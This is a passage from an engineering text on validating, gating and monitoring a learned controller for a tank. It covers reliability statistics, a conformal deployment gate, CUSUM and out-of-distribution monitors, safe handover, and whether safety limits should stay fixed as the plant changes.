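Engineers use a hardware-in-the-loop test to check the equipment that will run the policy, because a desktop simulator reveals little about it. They connect the actual control computer to a real-time simulation of the plant. The computer receives artificial sensor signals and sends its valve commands to the simulator. This can expose late commands, wrong units, rounding errors and poor handling of a lost signal, without risk of spilling liquid. Delays are worth checking for because the wheeled loader's safety filter sometimes sent its commands late.

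The next step is shadow operation, which Jang and colleagues also recommend. The policy receives live readings and calculates commands, but the existing controller still moves the valves. Engineers can compare the two sets of commands and investigate the differences. The readings reflect noise, drift and customer habits that the simulator may lack.

Shadow operation can't show what the policy's commands would have done. If a PID loop keeps the tank near 1.40 m all year, the policy never receives a reading of 1.85 m. A small error can also look harmless when the PID loop corrects the level before the next reading. If the policy controlled the valve, the same error could accumulate over many steps. The owner still needs a supervised trial in which the policy moves the valve within narrow limits and the independent trip is active.

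### Why failure-free tests prove so little

If a policy causes dangerous failures at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, an engineer needs a failure-free test long enough for this probability to fall to 5%, which happens when λT = ln 20 ≈ 3. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours therefore takes about 3 million hours, or 342 years, without a dangerous failure.

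| Rate to demonstrate with 95% confidence | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|
| 1 a year | 3 years |
| 0.1 a year, the tank's original demand rate | 30 years |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 1 in continuous operation | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 2 | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3 | 3,420 years |

One failure during the test raises the 342 years to about 540. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes an argument by Littlewood and Wright that, after fixing the fault, it is more conservative for developers to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. In one of the paper's examples, safety software has to handle 4,602 demands without failure to give 99% confidence that it will handle the next 46.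 Under the same assumptions, one failure roughly doubles the number of demands required.

A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than the plant would complete 3 million hours of simulated operation in about four months, and a hundred copies running in parallel could finish in little more than a day. But if the simulator never includes a sticking valve, no number of simulated hours will show how the policy responds to one.

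The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real operation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that each test case must be as likely to occur in testing as in operation. Runs from a search for failures don't meet this condition, because the search deliberately picks unusual cases. The engineer should search for failures first, then estimate the failure rate from fresh, representative runs.

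Tests can also be less independent than they appear. A thousand days of mild weather and steady orders are closer to one long test than to a thousand separate ones. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied the protection system of a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independence can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic". Their method lets an assessor include doubt about independence in the calculation, which leads to weaker reliability claims.

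An owner therefore can't establish a SIL for a policy just by running it. Even 342 identical plants running for a year would provide the evidence only if nobody changed the policy or the plants during that year. This is the main practical reason to rely on simpler enforcement mechanisms, which engineers can justify with a short proof and the failure records of ordinary parts.

### A statistical gate for new policies

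Although testing can't establish a SIL, it can help an owner reject bad policies. Jang and colleagues propose a way to do this in a simulator, with a known limit on one kind of mistake. Their method returns a verdict of "deploy", "no-deploy" or "abstain". If the verdict is "abstain", a conventional controller runs the plant.

The method starts with what the authors call a deployment contract. This specifies how often the policy will face different levels of sensor noise, delay, drift and other disturbances. In the experiments, 70% of scenarios are normal and 30% are stressful. Each simulated run gets a score, where 1 is best:

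score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time as a share of the run)

A run fails if it scores below 0.8. A policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the contract's scenarios.

The program then searches for the boundary between conditions the policy can handle and conditions in which it fails. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score in untested conditions and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. After 50 initial runs, it picks each new condition x by maximising

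a(x) = −|μ(x) − 0.8| + βσ(x) + γw(x)

Here μ is the predicted score, σ is its uncertainty, and w is larger for conditions that are common under the contract. The weight β is 2, and γ rises from 0.5 towards 2 during the search. The program therefore spends little time on conditions where the policy obviously succeeds or fails. It also spends less time on boundaries in conditions the plant will rarely face.

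A small neural network, the certifier, takes a summary of this search as input and outputs a number p between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning riskier policies. Because the certifier can be wrong, the method corrects its output using conformal prediction, a technique that uses past errors to set a limit on future ones. Jang and colleagues took 500 other policies and labelled each one safe (0) or unsafe (1) after fresh simulations under the contract. A policy's error is its label minus p, or zero if that is negative, so only underestimated risk counts. The correction q is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors.

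If a new policy comes from the same source as the 500, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The probability that it exceeds q is therefore at most 10%. The verdict follows from p and q:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Deploy | p + q ≤ 0.05 |
| No-deploy | p > 0.05 |
| Abstain | Anything else |

Averaged over the two simulators, 4.4% of the policies the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the comparison method that Jang and colleagues treat as the best. The method approved or rejected 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. False approvals were lower for papermaking (3.7%) than for the Tennessee Eastman process (5.1%), whose disturbances are more varied. Removing the option to abstain had the largest effect, raising false approvals to 16.4%.

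The advantage is smaller in a fairer comparison, where every method had to reach a verdict for 85% of policies. The rate was then 4.8% for the new method and 7.2% for the next-best method, which also searches for boundaries. The search took 152 simulated runs per policy, compared with 185 for that method and about 300 for two others. These figures exclude calibration, which takes another 250,000 runs at 500 scenarios for each of the 500 policies. The paper describes that many scenarios as enough for reliable labels. An owner can reuse the calibration for later policies of the same kind, but someone still has to train the 500 policies it requires.

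### What the guarantee covers

The proof guarantees at most a 10% probability that a policy is both unsafe and approved. It doesn't limit the share of approved policies that are unsafe, which matters more to an owner who has just received an approval. If the method approved only a fifth of all policies, half of those could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The 4.4% was measured in the experiments and isn't guaranteed elsewhere. The 88.6% includes rejections, so it doesn't show how many policies were approved.

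The 10% is also an average over policies drawn in the same way as the 500, which came from 18 training configurations with different random seeds. Owners usually train several policies and keep the one with the best results, and Jang and colleagues list this sort of selection among the things that invalidate the proof. One remedy would be to calibrate on policies that were each the best of a similar group, but that would multiply the training required.

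The method also can't approve any policy unless the correction q is at most 0.05, because p can't be negative. Safe policies always have an error of zero, so only unsafe ones can raise q. If 150 of the 500 policies are unsafe, every new policy gets a no-deploy or an abstention unless the certifier gives at least 101 of those 150 a p of 0.95 or more. If fewer than 50 are unsafe, q is zero however bad the certifier is. The guarantee still holds in that case, but only because less than about 10% of the policies were unsafe.

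Abstaining isn't automatically safe. The fallback in the experiments was a cautious form of model predictive control, and 11.2% of such controllers failed the same test when used alone, more than twice the rate among approved policies. An owner should therefore test the fallback under the same contract.

### Comparison with the SIL bands

An approved policy is allowed to fail in up to 5% of its runs. This limit can be converted into hourly failure rates because a papermaking run lasts 8 hours and a Tennessee Eastman run lasts 48.

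| | Papermaking | Tennessee Eastman |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted failures per hour | 6 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| Permitted failures in a year of continuous operation | 55 | 9 |
| Multiple of the upper limit for SIL 1 | About 600 | About 100 |

The comparison is harsh because a failed run isn't necessarily dangerous. The papermaking limits concern the weight and moisture of the paper, and breaking them injures nobody. But the comparison is also generous, because a run can include violations and still pass. Five seconds above its operating limit could make the tank overflow but would hardly change the violation rate of an eight-hour run. An average failure rate of 5% can also hide poor performance under stress. If all the failures occurred in the stressful 30% of scenarios, the policy could fail in one of every six stressful scenarios and still count as safe.

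The 5% figure falls in the SIL 1 band for low-demand functions only by coincidence, because that band measures failures per demand on a safety function, and an ordinary shift at a paper mill is not a demand. Jang and colleagues don't claim a SIL. They describe their method as an additional gate for plants that already have a validated simulator and a fallback controller, which seems the right use for it. The method could keep the tank's owner from installing a bad policy, but it can't justify assuming 0.1 demands a year on the trip.

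The results also depend heavily on conditions matching the contract. A 10% difference raised false approvals from 4.4% to 7.2%, and a 30% difference raised them to 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, but it requires someone to notice that the plant has changed and collect new data from it.

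## Monitoring the controller in operation

A runtime monitor is software that checks many of the safety argument's assumptions while the controller is operating. For the tank, the assumptions include that the valve closes in 10 seconds, the pump delivers at most 0.02 m³/s, the gauge reads correctly, and conditions are similar to those in the policy's training.

### What to watch

| Quantity | Check on the tank | Possible cause of a change |
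|---|---|---|
| Limits and rates | Level against 1.90 m; rise no faster than 2 cm/s | Failing control, or a stronger pump |
| Plant response | Measured rise in level against the rise predicted from the flow meters | A leak, a blocked pipe or a wrong gauge |
| Policy inputs | Level and flows, taken together, against the training data | Conditions in which nobody has tested the policy |
| Filter interventions | Corrections per day | A policy that no longer suits the plant |
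| Sensors and actuators | Frozen readings; the valve's closing time | Wear or a fault |
| Computing time | Longest interval between commands | An overloaded computer |

Monitoring average computing time isn't enough, so *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) records a learned controller's longest step as well as its average processor load. On the wheeled loader, for example, the longest interval was about twice the average.

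Interventions are easy to count because the filter already compares the policy's command with the one it applies. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) uses the intervention rate to help judge whether a policy still fits its shield after wear or a redesign. If the tank's filter goes from correcting the policy twice a day to ten times a day, something has changed, even if the level has never passed 1.90 m. The cause may be new customer habits rather than a fault. Interventions can also lead to more interventions, since they take the plant into states that were rare in the policy's training, a problem that *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes for robots.

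A steady intervention rate is not evidence that the filter is correct. If the filter assumes a valve takes 10 seconds to operate, it won't intervene any earlier when the valve starts taking 15 seconds.

### Residuals and cumulative sums

A residual is a measurement minus the value a model predicted. If the flow meters show 0.01 m³/s more liquid entering the tank than leaving, the level should rise at 1 cm/s. A measured rise of 0.8 cm/s gives a residual of −0.2 cm/s. Noise produces residuals in a healthy plant too, so the monitor needs a rule for when they are too large or last too long.

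The cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM) adds up small deviations:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + eₖ − μ₀ − κ)

Here eₖ is the latest residual, μ₀ is the average residual in a healthy plant, and κ is an allowance that stops noise from accumulating. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) sets κ to half the smallest shift the operator wants to detect. In a healthy plant S keeps returning to zero, but after a lasting shift of that size it climbs by about κ per step.

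*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) uses escalator maintenance records to show the benefit of accumulating evidence across observations. Its detector had enough evidence for an alarm by the 16th observation, even at a setting that allows one false alarm in about 3,000. A chart that judged each observation separately never detected the change, even at a setting that allows one false alarm in 50.

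### Catching a slow valve in time

Suppose a damaged seal suddenly increases the inlet valve's closing time from 10 to 15 seconds. With the filter unchanged, the next closure from full inflow would raise the level to 1.95 m and trip the tank, so the monitor has to raise the alarm before that happens. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) uses a similar standard for its detector, counting both a false alarm and a change not detected by its deadline as failures.

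In this example, the valve closes from full inflow about once a day, at unpredictable times, and also makes 100 smaller movements a day. The monitor times each small movement and scales the result to a full closure. Moving through a tenth of the valve's travel should take one second. If the timing error is typically half a second, scaling makes it 5 seconds, as large as the change the monitor has to find. The fault therefore shows clearly only in the sum S over many movements. With κ = 2.5 s and μ₀ = 0, residuals of 4, 9, 1 and 7 seconds bring S to 1.5, 8, 6.5 and 11.

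A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The figures below use a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed errors.

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the valve slows | Chance that a full-inflow closure comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 s | 9 days | 10 movements (2.5 hours) | 10% |
| 40 s | 6 months | 16 movements (3.9 hours) | 15% |
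| 50 s | 4 years | 20 movements (4.9 hours) | 18% |

Doubling the threshold roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 150 times rarer, so 40 seconds is a reasonable choice. An alarm that checked each movement separately, with the same false-alarm rate, would have a delay of about 500 movements, or five days.

If the valve slowed suddenly once every two years, a 15% chance of missing the deadline would add about 0.075 demands a year, most of the 0.1 that the owner assumed. Halving the timing error would help more than lowering the threshold. With a new threshold chosen to keep the same false-alarm rate, the delay would fall to about five movements and the chance of a miss to 5%. The control system could also close the valve completely every few hours while the tank is low. A full closure takes long enough that a half-second error hardly matters, so one test would reveal the fault.

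Gradual wear is easier to detect. When the closing time reaches 12 seconds, a closure from full inflow would peak at 1.92 m, above the operating limit but below the trip level. With the 40-second threshold, the detector would take about 170 movements, or less than two days, to detect a change of this size.

### Testing a learned safety certificate

The tank's barrier function comes from a formula. For complicated plants, a program may learn one from data, and the learned function can be wrong. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test such a function while the plant runs. Their function B is at least 1 outside the safe region and, if it is valid, never rises on average.

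The monitor starts with a score of M = 1. At every step it multiplies M by 1 + λδ, where δ is the latest change in B and λ is a weight chosen before that change is known. It raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. If B is valid, the probability of a false alarm during a run is at most α, however often the software checks the score. For a tank that runs all year, an engineer could treat each day as a run, and α = 0.01 would then allow up to about four false alarms a year on average.

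The guarantee doesn't limit the delay. Suppose α is 0.01, λ is 2 and B rises by 0.05 at every step. M then grows by 10% a step and takes 49 steps to reach 100. If B started at 0.2, it would reach 1 after 16 steps, so the plant could leave the safe region before M reaches 100.

### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much current conditions differ from the training data. One simple score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

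z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of readings, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. Suppose the tank's inflow was usually low when the level was high, with a correlation of −0.8. When the level is 1.5 standard deviations above average, the score is 2.5 if the inflow is 1.5 standard deviations below average and 22.5 if it is 1.5 above. The second score is higher because the combination is unusual, even though each reading is ordinary by itself.

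A high score means the policy has little relevant experience, but its next command may still be right. The score can also miss a fault. For example, a slow valve may leave every reading in its usual range. Other detectors therefore learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, and score the prediction error.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. It rates each detector by its AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a faulty step a higher score than a fault-free one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

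| Detector | Average AUROC | Average delay, out of a possible 334 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the next state by several networks | 0.874 | 272 |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 49 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 |

The detector with the best AUROC was the slowest of all eight, because its alarm threshold was the highest score in a set of fault-free data. An owner who chose by AUROC alone would get an alarm that often came too late or not at all. The poor CUSUM result shows how much that method depends on a suitable residual. The hardest fault changed the lander's response to only one of its four actions, and the best detector's AUROC on that fault was 0.636. A valve that slows only when closing has a similar fault, which is a good reason to time the valve directly.

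The detector in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only an average over each run and a measure of similarity to the training data. It needs about 600 times less computing than strong competitors and is about 5 percentage points more accurate. Its low computing needs would suit a small plant computer, but engineers would have to divide continuous operation into time windows, and long windows delay the alarm.

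*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) uses conformal prediction to guarantee the share of unfamiliar conditions that its detector finds. A detector that alarms constantly would also find a high share, so the owner needs to measure false alarms too.

### Monitors from temporal logic

Engineers can also write down a rule and have a program generate the monitor. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, present a tool that does this for signal temporal logic, a language for rules about measurements over time. If c is the commanded valve opening and p the measured one, both in percent, a rule for the tank is

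G( G[0,10](c ≤ 1) → F[0,10](p ≤ 2) )

G means "always", F means "at some point", and times are in seconds. The formula means that whenever the command to close lasts 10 seconds, the valve must be practically shut at some point in those 10 seconds.

A live monitor can't use future readings, so RTAMT waits until the end of the window and rewrites the rule in terms of the past:

H[0,10](c ≤ 1) → O[0,10](p ≤ 2)

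H means "throughout the last 10 seconds" and O means "at least once in the last 10 seconds".

RTAMT also calculates the kind of robustness score used in falsification. A valve that takes 15 seconds to close is still 33% open after 10 seconds, so it misses the 2% limit by 31 points. The ordinary score would be only −1, because changing the command by about one point would also satisfy the rule. RTAMT therefore offers a version that treats the command as given and scores only the valve's response, which gives −31.

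An assessor can read such a rule and check it against the safety requirement. But if the level is 1.80 m and inflow is full when the slow valve starts closing, the level has reached 1.93 m by the time the monitor reports the violation. The CUSUM on small movements is better for early warning.

### Results on process data

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column. Their monitor uses principal component analysis, which learns how measurements normally vary together. Every half minute, it checks 42 measurements and controller outputs for unusually large variations within the normal pattern and for departures from it. It confirms a fault after three abnormal samples in a row. The table compares the detection times with separate runs in which nobody intervened.

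| Fault | Confirmed after | Plant stops after |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor pressure sensor reads low | 1.0 minute | 188 minutes |
| Condenser loses cooling | 1.5 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Reflux pump stops | 2.0 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Hydrogen vent valve gradually loses capacity | 8.5 minutes | 168 minutes |

Detection left some time to respond in all four cases, though only five minutes for the pump. Identifying the fault was harder. In 20 scenarios, a rule-based diagnosis ranked a true fault first 14 times and always in the top three. A restricted vent and a faulty pressure sensor look similar at first, but the vent needs a mechanic and the sensor needs replacing.

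Results from a simulator may not carry over to a real plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on data from a simulated chemical plant and a real sodium test loop. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day. At that false-alarm rate, the better of two neural detectors flagged all the readings affected by sensor drift in the simulator but only 10% in the real loop. The best classical detector flagged all of them in both. For oscillating flows, the best classical detection rate fell from 100% in the simulator to 6% in the real loop. Blakely added the disturbances to recorded data, so the tests don't include the plant's reaction to them.

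Normal operation also changes. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, set thresholds that flagged 1% of normal training data from a water treatment testbed. On later data from the same testbed, four of five detectors flagged 78–80% of normal operation. Updating the detector's reference for "normal" can help, but it can also make the detector treat a fault as normal. One attack in the data lasted ten hours, and some of the updated detectors partly incorporated it into their reference. Staff should therefore confirm that the plant is healthy before they update a monitor.

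*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) reports better figures for a CUSUM that tracks the geometric structure of the data. The detector raised no false alarms in 2,000 unchanged sequences from the water testbed. On an electric motor with background vibration, it detected 998 of 1,000 changes, usually immediately, and raised the alarm too early for the other two. An owner would still need to measure the false-alarm rate on the actual plant over several seasons, since Shi and colleagues' thresholds also looked sound on the training data.

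### From a log entry to a trip

The response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much time is left.

| Response | Example of a trigger | Action on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Log | One unusual residual | Store the readings, the policy's command and the applied command |
| Alert | The valve's CUSUM passes 40 s | Ask staff to inspect the valve |
| Restrict authority | A test closure takes 15 s | Limit the inlet to half open |
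| Hand over | The policy's computer misses its deadline | Let the backup controller close the inlet |
| Trip | The level reaches 1.95 m | Shut the independent valve |

Restricting the controller's authority can prevent a demand on the trip without stopping deliveries. With the 15-second valve and an uncorrected filter, the level would peak at about 1.91 m after a closure from half inflow, instead of 1.95 m. If the evidence of a problem is serious, the response should skip the lower steps. The trip must work without an enabling signal from the monitor.

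For some faults, a shutdown is the only good response. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulations, 18 of 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop if nobody intervened. When language-model agents chose corrective actions and those actions were checked, three of the four models reduced the stops to between 5 and 8. With the smallest model, checking actions against fixed rules reduced the stops from 13 to 7, but using the same model to judge actions increased them to 15. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no single action evaluated could prevent a stop. The simulator paused while the agents worked, so the results don't account for the time a real plant would lose waiting for them.

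### Handing over safely

Handing over to the backup can disturb the plant at the worst moment. If the policy holds the valve at 60% and a PID controller starts at its usual 40%, the flow jumps. Engineers avoid this by setting the initial integral term so that the controller's first output matches the current valve position. If the proportional term adds 5 points to the 40%, the integral term must start at 15. Vyas and Mercangöz use this method, called bumpless transfer, when a loop returns from manual to automatic control. It shouldn't delay an emergency closure, where the sudden change is intended.

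The backup may also depend on the failed part, such as a gauge it shares with the policy, and the tank fills too fast for an operator to take over instead. False alarms cause unnecessary handovers, so a handover should usually require stronger evidence than an alert.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording how quickly a withdrawal of authority reaches the actuator and who approved the resulting state.

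Operators need to know which controller is active, what triggered the change and what to do next. A useful message would be "Backup has closed the inlet. Valve took 15 s to close, limit 10 s. Inspect before restoring." The display should also show the level from both gauges and the time left before the next limit. Vyas and Mercangöz's monitor estimates that time by dividing the remaining distance by the current rate of change. At 1.70 m and a rise of 0.5 cm/s, the level would reach 1.90 m in 40 seconds. If customers stopped drawing and the inlet stayed fully open, it would take only 10 seconds, so the display should show the worst case as well.

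### Falsified readings

A monitor can compare readings with each other and with a model, but it can't always detect fake ones. If an intruder replaces the level signal with plausible false values, the policy, the filter and the monitor may all work as designed while the tank overflows. In Blakely's tests, old readings presented as live ones went almost entirely undetected on both the simulator and the real plant, because every value had been a true reading when it was recorded and so looked normal.

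Adding more software that reads the same signal gives little protection. The trip's separate gauge helps, provided nobody can alter its signal through the control network. The monitor can also compare the two gauges and raise an alarm when their readings disagree.

Another defence is to add a small known signal to the commands and check that it appears in the measurements. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the strength of this signal for machine tools. A stronger signal makes detection more certain but control less accurate.

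IEC 62443, the international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, has owners group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between them. The tank's trip could have its own zone, separate from the learned controller's computer. Access rules should also cover the policy's weights, the filter's settings and the monitor's thresholds, because changing any of these could disable a protection without tampering with a sensor.

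The series grades protection by security levels, which describe the skill and resources of the attacker that a zone should withstand. These levels aren't failure probabilities, so an owner can't use them in the calculation for the tank's tolerable overflow frequency of 0.0005 a year. That calculation also assumes that the control and the trip fail independently, but an intruder who can reach both could make them fail together. The owner therefore has to show separately that no single intrusion can do this.

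## Whether constraints should stay fixed when the plant changes

When a monitor detects that the inlet valve has slowed, somebody has to decide whether the tank's limits should change. Some engineers want every limit to stay fixed until a formal review changes it. Others want limits to change with the plant's condition, and a third group would let a controller exceed a limit briefly when every alternative is worse. Much of this disagreement arises because they are talking about different limits.

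### One change, four levels

Suppose wear increases the inlet valve's closing time from 10 to 25 seconds. At full inflow with nobody drawing liquid, the level rises at an average of 1 cm/s while the valve closes, or 0.25 m in total. A filter that still starts closing the valve at 1.80 m would let the level reach 2.05 m, 5 cm above the brim. The independent trip would prevent the spill, but the old threshold would cause a demand on the trip every time the filter had to stop a full inflow alone. To keep the level within the 1.90 m operating limit, the enforcement threshold must drop to 1.90 − 0.25 = 1.65 m.

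Now suppose the valve is healthy and the owner fits a pump with half the capacity. The valve still takes 10 seconds to close from fully open, but the level rises by only 5 cm in that time, so the threshold can rise to 1.85 m.

| Level | Original plant | Valve closes in 25 s | Pump of half the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow | 2.00 m | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| Independent trip | 1.95 m | 1.95 m | 1.95 m |
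| Operating limit | 1.90 m | 1.90 m | 1.90 m |
| Enforcement threshold at full inflow | 1.80 m | 1.65 m | 1.85 m |

The overflow requirement stays the same, because neither change affects the height of the brim or the harm that spilled petrol can do. The trip has its own valve, so a slow inlet valve doesn't affect the trip's setting. With the smaller pump, the owner could in theory raise the trip to 1.97 m, but would have to alter a safety function to gain 2 cm.

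The owner can also restrict the action instead of the level. If the control system lets the slow valve open only 63% of the way, the level rises by 0.10 m during a closure and the threshold can stay at 1.80 m. The tank then fills more slowly but keeps the 0.15 m of height, or 150 litres, that it would lose with full inflow and a lower threshold.

### The case for fixed limits

Process safety specialists generally want limits changed only through a reviewed engineering change. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) describes such a policy at BP's Texas City refinery. The policy required a hazard analysis and a manager's authorisation for any change to a safe operating limit, and the CSB criticised the refinery for failing to apply it.

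The best argument for this policy is that a limit depends on many assumptions. For example, a threshold of 1.80 m is safe for a particular pump, valve, gauge and trip. A review can check these assumptions together, whereas an operator on shift, or a program that tracks one measurement, usually accounts for only some of them.

A program that moves limits can also raise a threshold because of a wrong reading, which can't happen when the threshold is fixed. If a faulty flow meter shows half the true inflow, the program raises the threshold to 1.85 m. The level then rises by the full 10 cm during a closure and reaches the trip.

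A valve can slow down in an afternoon, long before a committee meets. Engineers can allow for this by choosing the fixed threshold for the worst plant they are willing to operate. If they set it at 1.65 m from the beginning and stop filling whenever a test closure takes more than 25 seconds, the threshold is valid for every valve they allow. The owner loses 15 cm of usable height even while the valve is new. That may be acceptable for a tank, but the loss grows with the range of conditions. Allowing for a valve that might take 60 seconds would lower the threshold to 1.30 m.

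### The case for limits that follow conditions

Tomashevskiy (2026) argues in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* that safety goals can stay the same while the concrete constraints that serve them change. A car should always avoid collisions, but doing so may require a longer following distance in dense traffic.

In this account, a fixed constraint can fail in two ways. The controller may satisfy a constraint that no longer keeps the plant safe, as when the filter enforces the 1.80 m limit with a 25-second valve, or somebody may update the constraint correctly but too late for the controller to act on it. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, adds that a fixed constraint can become needlessly conservative, as 1.80 m would be with the smaller pump.

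In the tank example, keeping the threshold at 1.80 m after the valve slows makes the plant less safe, so the owner has in effect relaxed the protection without deciding to.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* includes a similar idea in its problem definition. Each operating condition can have its own costs and limits, and a policy that learns a new condition must still meet the limits for the earlier ones. This requirement makes sense for the tank because repairing the valve brings back a condition that the policy may not have operated under for months.

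Limits that change with conditions are only as reliable as the program's information about those conditions. Tomashevskiy claims safety only if detection and prediction are accurate, changes are limited in size, and a permitted action or workable fallback exists. Defenders of fixed limits doubt these assumptions.

However, the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. If the program mistakenly detects a slower valve, it lowers the threshold to 1.65 m and the owner loses some capacity until someone corrects it. If it mistakenly detects a smaller pump, it can raise the threshold too far and trip the tank. An owner can therefore reasonably let software tighten a limit on weaker evidence than it needs to loosen one.

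### Standards that fix the formula

Machinery standards already allow a limit to vary, provided that the rule for calculating it doesn't. ISO 13855 specifies how far a safeguard, such as a light curtain, must be from a dangerous machine part. The 2010 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019) reproduces, gives the distance as

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from detection until the danger has ended, and C allows for how far a hand can reach past the safeguard before triggering it. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a machine that stops in 0.3 seconds needs its safeguard 0.48 m plus C away. If the stopping time increases to 0.5 seconds, the distance becomes 0.80 m plus C, so the safeguard has to move back by 0.32 m. The requirement that nobody reaches a moving part stays the same.

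The standard notes that temperature, valve switching times and ageing affect T. Where stopping time can deteriorate, it recommends measures such as a device that monitors the brakes, or checks of a type and frequency defined in the user's manual. It also warns that the method may not apply if the machine's stopping behaviour is unpredictable. The tank's formula has the same weakness. If a sticking valve closes in 10 seconds one day and 40 the next, its average closing time is useless for setting a threshold.

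The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), adds distances that change while a machine is moving. It defines speed and separation control, a safety function that adjusts a machine's speed or path to keep it far enough from people. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the basic formula is now S = K × T + D_DS + Z. D_DS is the new allowance for reaching past the safeguard, and Z allows for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. For some moving machines, engineers also add the distance the machine travels before it stops.

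Take a vehicle that needs 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². The distances below leave out D_DS and Z.

| Vehicle speed | Time to stop | Vehicle travels | Person walks | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.70 s | 0.45 m | 1.12 m | 1.57 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.45 s | 0.16 m | 0.72 m | 0.88 m |

The required separation can change many times a minute without a new review each time, because engineers have already validated the formula and the braking data. The tank's owner could treat the enforcement threshold the same way. Engineers would review the calculation 1.90 m − (maximum rise rate × closing time ÷ 2) once, along with the range of closing times for which it is valid, and software would insert the measured values. The measurement of closing time would then be part of the protective mechanism and need the same scrutiny as the rest of it.

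Process plants also have controlled start-up overrides, which suspend a safety function for a short time. A pump with a low-flow trip could never start without one, because there is no flow until the pump runs. The safety logic therefore bypasses the trip for, say, 20 seconds after the start command and then restores it automatically. IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep running with part of a safety function bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. The tank's overflow trip needs no such override, because normal filling never has to pass 1.95 m.

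### The case for temporary relaxation

Sometimes no available action satisfies every limit. Suppose the inlet valve suddenly starts taking 25 seconds to close when it is fully open and the level is 1.68 m, already above the new threshold of 1.65 m. Even if the filter starts closing the valve immediately, the level will reach 1.93 m unless someone draws liquid. A controller that treats 1.90 m as a hard limit then has no valid plan.

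One response is to shut the plant down whenever a limit becomes impossible to meet. On the tank, this means missing a few deliveries. A large unit must later be restarted, and the CSB cites a finding by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, that process safety incidents happen five times more often during start-up than in normal operation. A limit that forces a shutdown after every small excursion could therefore increase the total risk. This is the best argument for allowing some excursions, although it applies only where the plant can safely keep running.

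Model predictive control handles these conflicts with the same soft constraints that some safety filters use. A slack variable s measures how far a plan exceeds the limit:

minimise J + ρ·s, subject to h ≤ 1.90 + s and 0 ≤ s ≤ 0.04

J is the plan's ordinary objective value, h is the predicted level in metres at each step, and ρ is the penalty. In the example above, the smallest possible s is 0.03, so the controller closes the valve at full speed and allows a peak of 1.93 m. Capping s at 0.04 keeps the predicted level in every plan at least 1 cm below the trip level. If no plan fits under the cap, the backup controller should close the inlet and rely on the trip for any further protection.

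The form of the penalty affects whether the controller stays within the limit. Suppose the owner gains one unit for each extra centimetre of liquid in the tank. With a penalty of 10 units per centimetre of slack (the height above the limit), exceeding the limit always loses more than it gains. If the penalty is instead 10 times the square of the slack, a small excess gains more than it loses, and the net gain is highest when the level stays 0.05 cm above the limit. A weaker squared penalty makes this excess larger, because the controller is trading violations of the limit for extra liquid.

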